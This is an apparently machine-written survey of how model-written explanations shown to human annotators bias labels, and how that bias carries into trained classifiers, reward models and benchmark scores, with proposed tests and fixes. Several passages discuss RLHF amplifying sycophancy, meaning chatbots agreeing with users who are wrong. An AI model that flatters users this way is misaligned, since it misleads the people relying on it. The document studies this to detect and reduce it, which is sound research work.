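Expert labels don't always show whether assistance made annotators more accurate. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. The classifier showed heatmaps rather than written explanations, and was deliberately wrong about 30% of the time. Measured against the public dataset's labels, accuracy rose significantly with the classifier's help, from 60.4% to 65.3%.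 A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. There was also no significant gain across all 50 images when the researchers counted the indeterminate ones as all healthy or all arthritic.

Seeing the classifier's output raised accuracy, measured against the public labels, by 7.7 points on the indeterminate images and 2.5 points on the rest. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public collection, so on images that the panel couldn't classify, its output pushed students toward that collection's conventions. Baltay and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit depends on which experts define a correct answer. They don't claim that the panel was right, since its members agreed only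 slightly with one another (a kappa of 0.18 across five grades).

If a task has written rules or known facts, blind adjudication can show which labels are better. The project gives the items on which the assisted and unassisted majorities differ to experts who haven't read the explanations and don't know which group chose which label. Suppose the experts side with the assisted majority on 42 of 60 such items. That is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 80%, so the assisted labels are the better standard for disputed items. The experts should also check some items on which the majorities agree, because both can be wrong. If the experts can't agree with each other, the project has no basis for treating either set of labels as the standard.

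A project can test whether explanations teach the guidelines by adding the apparent lesson to the guidelines and giving them to a new unassisted group. For example, if the explanations always count jokes as hate speech, the new guidelines would too. If this group's labels match the assisted ones, the explanations were mostly supplying a missing rule, and the original unassisted labels were a poor standard. If a gap remains, something besides the rule is influencing annotators' labels. Whoever is responsible for the guidelines also has to endorse the rule. The examples in ReasonScaffold came from the model, so annotators may have learned where the model draws the line between labels, which isn't necessarily where the project would draw it.

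For subjective questions, it helps to have some unassisted annotators label the same items again a few weeks later. If they often contradict their earlier answers, their labels are noisy and the project needs more labels. If they repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, their readings differ consistently, and an explanation that makes them agree is overriding those readings. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check. There is no accepted rule for how long to wait before relabeling.

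### How far a result carries

Expertise may reduce the influence of explanations, but project teams shouldn't assume it does. Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers could be unusually easy to influence, and that specialists or people with ties to the community represented in the data might resist more. In the MIT Solve experiment, however, experts followed GPT-4's recommendations about as much as the community screeners did. James adds that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while sharing a bias, so their agreement isn't evidence that they resisted the explanations' influence.

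Pay and deadlines could have the opposite effect. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers averaged 35 minutes on a task with a recommended time of 20 to 30, so most were probably not rushing. James cites research in which flat payments rewarded speed and tight deadlines encouraged superficial judgements, which can also inflate agreement. A test with unhurried annotators may therefore understate how much a team with quotas would rely on explanations. Paying for accuracy isn't a reliable fix, since the bonus in the greenhouse-gas experiment had no clear effect.

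Results don't generalise well between tasks that differ in how easily annotators can check the model. He, Naphade and Huang first tried their procedure on academic abstracts, but their pilot participant accepted nearly every label, perhaps because the text was too specialised to judge, so they switched to tweets. One person's behaviour proves little, but participants in the much larger greenhouse-gas experiment also missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Finding little bias in sentiment labels is therefore weak evidence about legal or medical labels.

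The size of the influence also depends on the **model**. With text suggestions in the New York experiment, majorities adopted 65% of the themes suggested by Llama 3.1 but more than 80% of those suggested by GPT-4. Both models are now old, as is GPT-4o, which *Prompting in the Dark* used. Old experiments are good evidence that model output can change labels, but they don't show how much labels would gain or lose with a current model. An old finding of no influence is even weaker evidence, because the model may just have written the explanations too badly to persuade people.

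## Tracing the bias into trained models and evaluations

Explanations can make the average annotator more accurate and still make the finished labels worse. This can happen because a majority vote doesn't remove errors that most annotators share.

Suppose five annotators label an item with two possible labels, and each independently has a probability e of being wrong. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

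majority error = 10·e³(1 − e)² + 5·e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

If e is 30% on every item, this comes to 16.3%. Now suppose explanations cut each annotator's error to 20% on the four fifths of items where the model is right, but raise it to 60% on the rest. (All these rates are invented.)

| | One annotator's error | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, all items | 30% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
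| Assisted, model right (four fifths) | 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| Assisted, model wrong (one fifth) | 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| Assisted, all items | 28% | 18.3% | 17.0% |

With assistance, average individual error falls from 30% to 28%, but majority error rises from 16.3% to 18.3%. Voting increases error when individuals are wrong more than half the time, so a 60% individual error rate becomes a 68% majority error rate. Hiring more annotators doesn't fix this. With 25 per item, the unassisted majority is almost always right, but the assisted majority is still wrong on about a sixth of items.

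In practice, unassisted annotators' errors are never fully independent, because some items mislead nearly everyone, so the 16.3% estimate is probably too low. A project with gold labels can check this by drawing random panels of five annotators from each condition and comparing how often the majority label is wrong.

### What a classifier learns from each kind of error

Much of the machine-learning literature treats label errors as purely random, as Chew and colleagues point out. Random errors are the easy case, for a reason that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out. Suppose a coin toss flips each label with the same probability η, which is below one half. A classifier whose true error rate is R will then disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

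disagreement = η + R × (1 − 2η)

With η at 20%, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error of 15% disagrees with 29%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, so training that minimises disagreement will select it if there are enough labels. The number needed grows with 1 ÷ (1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 when η is 20%.

Label errors that follow a pattern can make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. Suppose 10% of posts are harmless jokes, and explanations persuade most annotators to label all of them hateful. A classifier that is right about every post will then match only 90% of the labels, while one that wrongly marks the jokes as hateful can match them all. Training on these labels favors the second classifier, and collecting more labels in the same way will strengthen that bias.

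Diochnos's chapter also helps identify two conditions that limit the harm from label errors. If the error rate stays below one half on every item, the right label remains the more likely one everywhere, even when errors are more common on hard items than on easy ones. And an adversary who chooses which labels to flip makes learning no harder than random flips do, as long as the labels the adversary can change are selected at random. Wrong explanations can break both conditions, because they tend to occur on the same kinds of item and can push the error rate on those items above one half.

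Wrong labels can reduce a model's accuracy much more when they follow a pattern than when they are scattered. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) tested both kinds of error on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. At high error rates, accuracy was 61.65% with scattered errors and 33.39% with patterned ones. The model coped fairly well with a small share of patterned errors.

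The nearest evidence for text comes from classifiers trained on LLM labels that no human reviewed. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports lower performance, unstable predictions and learning that levelled off early, with the worst results on complex tasks and rare categories. Filtering the labels and combining several classifiers helped only partly. Rare categories are vulnerable because a few consistent labelling mistakes can affect a large share of their training examples. The effects should be milder when people label with an explanation in view, since annotators reject some of the model's answers.

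### What a reward model learns

Chatbot developers usually train on "A is better" labels in two steps. They first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference. Suppose unassisted raters choose flattering and plain answers equally often, so the gap is zero. If explanations that praise warmth lead raters to choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, the gap becomes ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

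The second step can turn that modest gap into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the training, which multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If the chatbot originally flattered users half the time, and its answers differ in nothing else that raters care about, the odds of flattery become 1.5^β. The chatbot then flatters users in 60% of answers when β is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10.

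Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For questions in which the user suggested a false answer or challenged the model's own, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They also had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less on the others.

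This is good evidence that a tilt in the scores affects behaviour. The earlier link, from biased raters to tilted scores, rests on a proof that assumes unlimited data. According to the proof, the direction of the tilt depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply, so measuring the influence of explanations by counting which side wins more comparisons can give the wrong answer. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11. The reward model will then score correction higher on average, although agreement wins most of the comparisons.

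In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels in a dataset of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Swapping a random 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on clean test pairs by 0.9 percentage points but changed its preference on 11.3% of those pairs. These figures imply that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, total accuracy reflected little of the change, as in the Delaware news study.

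The effect also depended on which labels Wu swapped. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences changed the small model's choice on 23% of test pairs. Swapping them on the 30% that were the closest calls changed it on 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). This is worrying because explanations probably have the most influence on close calls, where raters have no firm view. But the experiment is best read as a worst case, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while an explanation would move only some of the raters, in directions that vary with the pair.

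*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgements instead of binary choices. Random errors in the grades steadily lowered performance on clean data, but systematic shifts barely changed it, probably because a uniform shift keeps the answers in the same order. Explanations that make raters harsher may therefore do little harm to a reward model unless they make raters harsher about one kind of answer in particular, which will change what the model rewards.

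### The New York experiment in full

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on New York conversations provides the best evidence on how assisted labels affect later uses. It had 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations according to the preprint, but the conference abstract gives 350 annotators. Each person worked in one condition and labelled about 20 excerpts, choosing from a list of 20 themes.

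GPT-4's suggestions were shown in one of three ways: as a list of tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as themes already highlighted on the form. One partial replication used Llama 3.1's suggestions, and another used conversations from Boston. The main measure was overlap, the share of the model's suggested themes that the crowd also applied.

| Annotators who must agree | Overlap, unassisted | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
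|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three displays, so telling annotators that the tags came from AI did not prevent the shift. Annotators given suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of majority labels to grade GPT-4. Their measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and false alarms:

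F1 = 2 × (excerpts where both apply the theme) ÷ (excerpts where the model does + excerpts where the crowd does)

Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels were made with its own suggestions. Neither model's answers had changed. On trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82, but on hopes for life after the pandemic it stayed at 0.81, because annotators had mostly agreed with it even without seeing its suggestions.

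The labels also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations, because the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data went from rare (4 occurrences) to common (19).

The experiment did not test explanations. A project that shows a label with an explanation is still showing a label, so shifts of this size are possible on subjective tasks. It is uncertain whether explanations would add to the shift. They increased agreement with GPT-4 on subjective criteria at MIT Solve, but they helped people reject wrong answers on the law-school questions. We can infer even less from the experiment about explanations shown without a label. Schroeder and colleagues also did not train any models on the labels they collected.

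### Grading a model on labels it helped to write

The jump from 0.47 to 0.79 is an example of circular evaluation, in which a model's output affects the labels that later serve as its answer key. The earlier notation shows how large the distortion can be. If there are two labels and each annotator's label serves as a key, the model's measured accuracy is the share of those labels that match its own. Assistance changes this share by

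rise in measured accuracy = a·g + (1 − a)·h

whereas the labels' own accuracy changes by a·g − (1 − a)·h. The loss h has switched sign, so every annotator whom the model misleads raises its score. In the earlier example, where the model was right on 80% of items, the gain was 5 points and the loss 15, measured accuracy would rise by 7 points. The labels would have become one point more accurate, and the model would be exactly as good as before.

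This favours the model that wrote the explanations over other models graded on the same labels. Using the labels to grade only other models reduces the problem but may not remove it, because language models tend to make similar choices. Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's, well above either model's F1 against labels from unassisted people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) likewise found that models agreed with each other more than with manual labels. It also found no significant overall relationship between a model's F1 and the bias in a correlation based on its labels, so picking the model with the best F1 does not protect against that bias.

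High agreement among annotators does not protect against bias either, as the last section showed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias later estimates even when accuracy and agreement are high.

### Training on both sets of labels

The direct test of whether the bias reaches a trained model is to train the same model twice, once on assisted labels and once on unassisted labels of the same items. No study appears to have done this for LLM explanations. The existing evidence covers separate steps, from explanations to labels, from patterned errors to models, and from reward scores to behaviour, but nobody has traced one set of explanations through all of them.

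The closest precedent, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), involved no AI assistance. In that study, 917 crowdworkers labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five randomly assigned screen layouts. For example, some annotators answered both questions on one screen, while others answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts.

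Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, repeated the training ten times, and tested every classifier on all five sets of labels for the other 750. Accuracy on the combined test labels, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Changing the layout therefore affected the trained models, but the differences in their scores were small.

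In the published figures for hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48–0.60 between the majority labels from different layouts, but 0.75–0.84 between the classifiers' predictions. Training seems to have averaged out much of the random disagreement. It should remove less of the bias from explanations, because an explanation pushes everyone who reads it the same way on a given item.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare two short runs of a vehicle in a simple game. Showing them a calculated score for each run, or training them to apply a particular rule, moved their choices toward that rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a way to get better-aligned reward functions, since learning works best when people choose in the way the algorithm assumes. A misleading explanation could shift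 preference labels in the same way.

A test for explanations can follow Kern and colleagues' design. The project splits the items into a training set and a test set, and randomly assigns annotators to label the training items with or without explanations. Each training item gets the same number of labels in both conditions. The project then trains the same base model separately on each condition's labels, with the same settings. The test labels have to come from other annotators who have seen no model output, because carry-over could otherwise make them resemble the assisted labels.

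Collecting a second, assisted set of test labels shows how misleading the usual check would be. The scores here are invented.

| Training labels | Score on unassisted test labels | Score on assisted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 80% | 78% |
| Assisted | 76% | 85% |

A team that shows annotators explanations for every item and tests on a held-out portion of those labels would see only the 85% score. It would miss that assistance lowered the score against independent labels by 4 points.

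Several additions make the result easier to interpret:

- **Gold labels** for at least some test items. If the explanations corrected real mistakes, unassisted test labels will unfairly penalise the model that learned the corrections.
- **A second unassisted training set**, from different annotators. The difference between two models trained on unassisted labels shows how much variation to expect without any explanations.
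- **A random-error version.** If assistance changed 8% of the labels, the project can flip a random 8% of the unassisted labels and train on those. If the assisted model does worse than this one, the pattern of the changes matters as well as their number.
- **A comparison of mistakes.** The trained model's errors should be checked against those of the model that wrote the explanations. Total accuracy can stay the same while the two sets of errors become more alike.

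Retraining with different random starting points shows how much the training process varies, but not how much a new group of annotators would change the result. Measuring that requires resampling the annotators and retraining on their labels.

Tests of reward models should also cover the answers the models select. Wu used reward models trained on corrupted labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers per prompt, then scored the chosen answers with a model trained on clean labels. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, yet the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. To test for bias from explanations, unassisted raters should judge the selected answers without knowing which reward model chose them.

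### Correcting with a random unassisted subset

A project that already has a large set of assisted labels doesn't have to discard it. If it wants an average, such as the share of hateful posts, it can collect unassisted labels for a random subset and use them to estimate the shift:

corrected mean = mean of all assisted labels + mean of (unassisted − assisted) on the subset

Suppose 42% of 10,000 posts have the assisted label "hateful". The project draws 500 of them at random and has new annotators label them without help. In this subset, 43% are hateful by the assisted labels and 35% by the unassisted ones, so

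corrected mean = 42% + (35% − 43%) = 34%

The margin of error depends on how often the two labels differ. If 50 of the 500 posts were hateful only with assistance and 10 only without it, 12% differ, and the standard error is

√((0.12 − 0.08²) ÷ 500) = 1.5 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 31% to 37%. The 500 unassisted labels alone would give 35%, plus or minus 4.2 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 1,000 unassisted labels.

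The correction can also make things worse. If the labels differed on 30% of the subset, with the same average shift, the margin would be 4.7 points, and the project would do better to ignore the assisted labels. This can easily happen with one label per post, because two people often disagree even when neither has seen an explanation. Comparing majority assisted labels with majority unassisted labels reduces the problem.

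*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested a general version of this correction on language-model labels used to estimate how categories such as hate speech vary between platforms. Estimates from 300 human-labelled comments alone had a typical error of 5.23 points. Adding the models' labels and the simple correction raised the error to between 5.67 and 5.99 points for two of the models and 6.25 for the third.

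A refined version, which first learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other information, reduced the error to 4.81–4.86. But one model's uncorrected labels had an even lower error, 3.26. A correction removes bias but adds sampling noise, and when the bias and the subset are both small, the added noise can outweigh the benefit. Wang and Li also found that keeping a model's probabilities for each category, instead of only its top choice, made both kinds of correction more accurate.

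For this method to work, every item must have a known chance of being selected for the subset. If those chances differ, the difference between each item's assisted and unassisted labels must be weighted by one divided by that item's chance of selection. Choosing only the items that annotators found difficult would give the wrong correction for the rest. The subset must also come from the same period as the other labels, with the same guidelines and the same model writing the explanations, and its annotators must work without help. Even then, the correction moves the average toward what unassisted annotators would have said, which is an improvement only if their labels are the right standard.

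A corrected average doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, so it can't repair a training set. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss on the subset with AI labels − loss on the subset with human labels)

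Xia and colleagues' method also reweights the subset if its answers came from a different source than the rest. They report that in tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, the method brought chatbots close to the performance of those trained entirely on human labels. They warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels doesn't generally remove the bias. Replacing "AI labels" with "assisted labels" in the formula would adapt the method to explanations, though they did not test that use.

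A project can use influence functions to find the individual labels that harm a model. These functions estimate how much each training label raises or lowers the model's error on a trusted set. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped 4–7% of the labels in a preference dataset to favour long or sycophantic answers. Their method found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o did. They also applied it to the original dataset, where human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. An unassisted subset could serve as the trusted set here, but about half the flags in that review were false alarms, so someone would still have to relabel the flagged items without seeing the explanations.

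## Changing the procedure and testing again

A project that finds label bias can stop showing explanations, but it then also loses any corrections they led to. It can instead change what annotators see, when they see it, or which items come with help. A good change keeps most of the gain g on items the model gets right and removes most of the loss h on the rest.

### Google DeepMind's ten groups

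Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the most useful comparison of these options in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They tested nine forms of assistance against unassisted work. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the gold label.

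The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached that verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, a much higher share than the typical unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while majority votes by unassisted people were right about 71% of the time.

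Those 280 sentences are a hard test for any form of assistance, because the LLM is worse at the task than the people it helps. The researchers split Prolific workers into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, so that working under one condition couldn't affect anyone's answers in another. The table shows how often individual raters were right. Figures marked "about" are percentages converted from the published regression coefficients.

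| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning but no verdict | about 78% or more | about 53–57% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% |
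| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | about 69% | about 58% |

### Showing sources instead of arguments

Showing raters the search results and quotations the model found leaves them to draw the conclusion themselves. This raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong. Total accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine forms of assistance.

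Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by another 5 to 7 points where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did 16 to 19 points worse than people with no help.

The search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to come from having the relevant passages picked out. As earlier sections described, that selection can also steer people, and this experiment could have missed that effect. The researchers point out that "wrong" refers only to the AI's final verdict. Its quotations may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, in which case raters were reading good evidence in both columns of the table. A project that adopts this procedure should therefore also test items where the quotations are misleading or leave out something important.

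The main drawback is that sources slow raters down. All nine forms of assistance did, but search results and quotations slowed them more than most, perhaps because people followed the links. Sources also help only if they are fairly easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. For a possibly hateful comment, suitable sources would be the earlier messages in the thread and the relevant clause of the guidelines, both short enough to read in full.

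### Hiding the suggested label

A team that wants to keep the reasoning can remove the verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw reasoning without a verdict lost roughly 4 to 8 points where the AI was wrong, less than half the loss among raters who saw both. They still gained at least 7 points where it was right. Raters who saw only the verdict also lost between 4 and 8 points where the AI was wrong. None of these smaller losses was statistically significant, but with about 70 raters per group, they could easily be real.

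The largest losses came from showing a verdict together with reasons for it. Many projects display both, and this result suggests that removing either one is worth trying.

Hiding the label is easy, but it may achieve little if the reasoning gives the label away, so the leakage test matters here. Hiding the label can also slow people down. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that removing the direct answer from an LLM's advice on difficult questions reduced over-reliance, but people took longer to work through the advice.

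### Showing opposed explanations

Showing annotators an argument for each label should stop them from settling on the only argument they have read. The Google DeepMind researchers showed raters two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters did about as well as those with no help, both when the AI's usual verdict was right and when it was wrong.

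Showing explanations for both sides removes the bias, but it also removes the benefit, and annotators have to read much more. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored them. They also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so a better version might help more. But *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier work that found a similar pattern, including the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which opposed explanations reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance.

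Sources therefore look like the better choice for factual labels. Opposing explanations might be more useful on subjective items, where the aim is to preserve the natural spread of opinion, but the Google DeepMind task didn't test this because every sentence had a gold label.

### Requiring a first answer

Annotators who have to answer before seeing the explanation must read the item properly, and they then have their own view to compare with the model's. Researchers call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the model's answer. As in a before-and-after test, people may stick to their first answer even when the model's advice is good.

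The most direct test is by Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups, two of which had AI help with 12 classroom scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and both had to match an expert key. Half the AI recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, based on the inference that this pupil wasn't engaged.

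One group answered before seeing the recommendation, and the other saw it from the start. Both could revise their answer once. When the recommendation was misleading, the group that answered first was right 53.5% of the time and the other group 37.3%. In the first group, 26% of final answers copied both parts of the misleading recommendation, compared with 47% in the other group.

When the recommendation was right, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. This difference wasn't significant, but that doesn't show that a first answer does no harm. The published confidence interval corresponds to anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. Suppose the model is right on 90% of a project's items. A benefit of 16.2 points on the other 10% adds 1.6 points to total accuracy, and a loss of only 1.8 points on the 90% would cancel it. Yan doesn't claim equivalence, and a project that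 aims to improve total accuracy would need a far larger test. The result is more encouraging if the main concern is shared errors on the items the model gets wrong.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found some of this under-reliance in a related design. Eighty people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In half the trials they saw the AI's prediction immediately, and in the other half only if they asked, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't change. People did slightly worse with optional advice when the AI was right, and not significantly better when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on only 12 of the 160 pairs, so the experiment could have missed a benefit there. Letting people choose when to look isn't the same as requiring an answer, but people miss good advice either way.

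A more favourable result comes from *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), which gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. Those who could answer before using ChatGPT got 66.7% right, against 48.8% for those who had ChatGPT from the start and 33% for those without it. But the first answer was optional, and ChatGPT's replies were always right. People who could answer first also used about twice as many of the prepared prompts (1.33 per person, against 0.63). The improvement may have come from using the AI more, and using it more would do harm if its answers were wrong.

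Forcing interventions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, and three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that these designs may make people defer to the AI more in some settings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which stricter designs improve decisions but people find them harder to use.

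If a project does require a first answer, it should save that answer as a separate label. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements in which, when the AI was wrong, people who made their judgements before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who made theirs afterwards. Saving both answers lets the project choose which one to use for each kind of item. The first answers still aren't a clean unassisted baseline, because explanations that annotators saw on earlier items influence them.

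### Warning annotators

Adding a warning is a popular remedy because it takes almost no effort. The evidence that it works is mixed, and the results are discouraging in the studies whose tasks are closest to labelling.

Concern about this kind of anchoring among expert annotators goes back at least to *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), in which four policy experts assigned topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. When the experts could see GPT-4's suggested topics, their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, and they worked more than twice as fast.

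Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning about anchoring. Six analysts assigned topics to passages from 12 school improvement plans. They agreed with the LLM 54.6% of the time unassisted and 73.4% with its suggestions. When the instructions also explained anchoring and asked them to be sceptical, they still agreed 71.4% of the time. The warned analysts were also the fastest, at 90 words a minute compared with 74 without help, which doesn't suggest that they checked more closely.

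With six analysts, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from the warning. Every analyst also did the warned condition last, so practice could explain the speed, and they had already worked with unwarned suggestions. Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts used any of the 13 topics, and they interpret this as a sign of stable results. But unchanged totals can hide changes on individual passages, as they did in the Delaware news study, and agreement with the LLM clearly rose.

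Larger experiments give slightly more evidence that warnings help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of tissue for a fictitious disease, with suggestions from an AI that always got one kind of image wrong. In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced the errors they copied, but the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time did not. In the second, a general warning that AI can be biased lowered the error rate on the affected images from about 30% to 17%.

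The third experiment repeated the general warning and added an unassisted group. While the AI was on, warned participants made errors on 32% of the affected images and unwarned participants on 35%, compared with 4% for people working alone. After the AI was switched off, the rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the unassisted group. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced carry-over, because the unwarned group still differed significantly from the unassisted group and the warned group no longer did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is only weak evidence for that conclusion. The AI also gave no reasons for its suggestions, and reasons might make a warning easier to forget.

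The tutorial for raters in the Google DeepMind experiments said the assistant made mistakes, a notice above its output said it could be misleading, and each verdict carried the words "could be incorrect". Their accuracy still fell by up to 19 points where the assistant was wrong, though the loss might have been worse without the warnings, which every assisted group had. Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a further round, raters who got at least 80% of their labels right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were right only about 40% of the time.

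*To Rely or Not to Rely?* is the main counterexample among studies of LLM advice. It tested three changes, and on law-school questions a disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked best, without significantly slowing people down. So it makes sense to keep a warning on the screen and state the error rate, but not to count the warning as a fix until a test shows that h has fallen.

### Sending only some items to assisted review

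A project can also use the model's confidence to decide which items people review. *Human-AI Complementarity* accepted the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident and used the majority vote of unassisted people on the other 280. This combination was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

This works only if the model is more accurate when it is more confident, which isn't guaranteed. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the benefit might be smaller on new sentences.

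Routing can also leave label bias uncorrected, because the model alone decides the labels for the items it is confident about. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of these 1,638 sentences, which leaves roughly 126 wrong labels that nobody reviewed, or about 60% of all the errors remaining in the combined labels. A project that uses routing should therefore also send a random sample of the confident items to unassisted people.

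Routing also changes which assistance is suitable. People receive the items on which the model is least reliable, so these are the worst items on which to show its full reasoning and verdict. The researchers tried varying the kind of assistance raters got by confidence level, but this did no better than using one kind throughout.

In Duolingo's procedure for *WhoSaidIt*, annotators label first without seeing the model's output, and a senior expert then reviews selected cases where the annotator and the model disagree. If the case remains ambiguous, the annotator's label stands. The expert also audits a random sample of labels, which can catch mistakes that the annotator and the model share. The model still had some influence on the labels, because Duolingo's experts had used GPT-4o's summaries of earlier labels to help write the guidelines. They reviewed and edited its suggestions, but a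 test that only compares annotators with and without explanations wouldn't detect a rule that entered the guidelines this way.

### When the raters got better

The Google DeepMind researchers later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations and search results no longer helped. The fullest assistance, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%.

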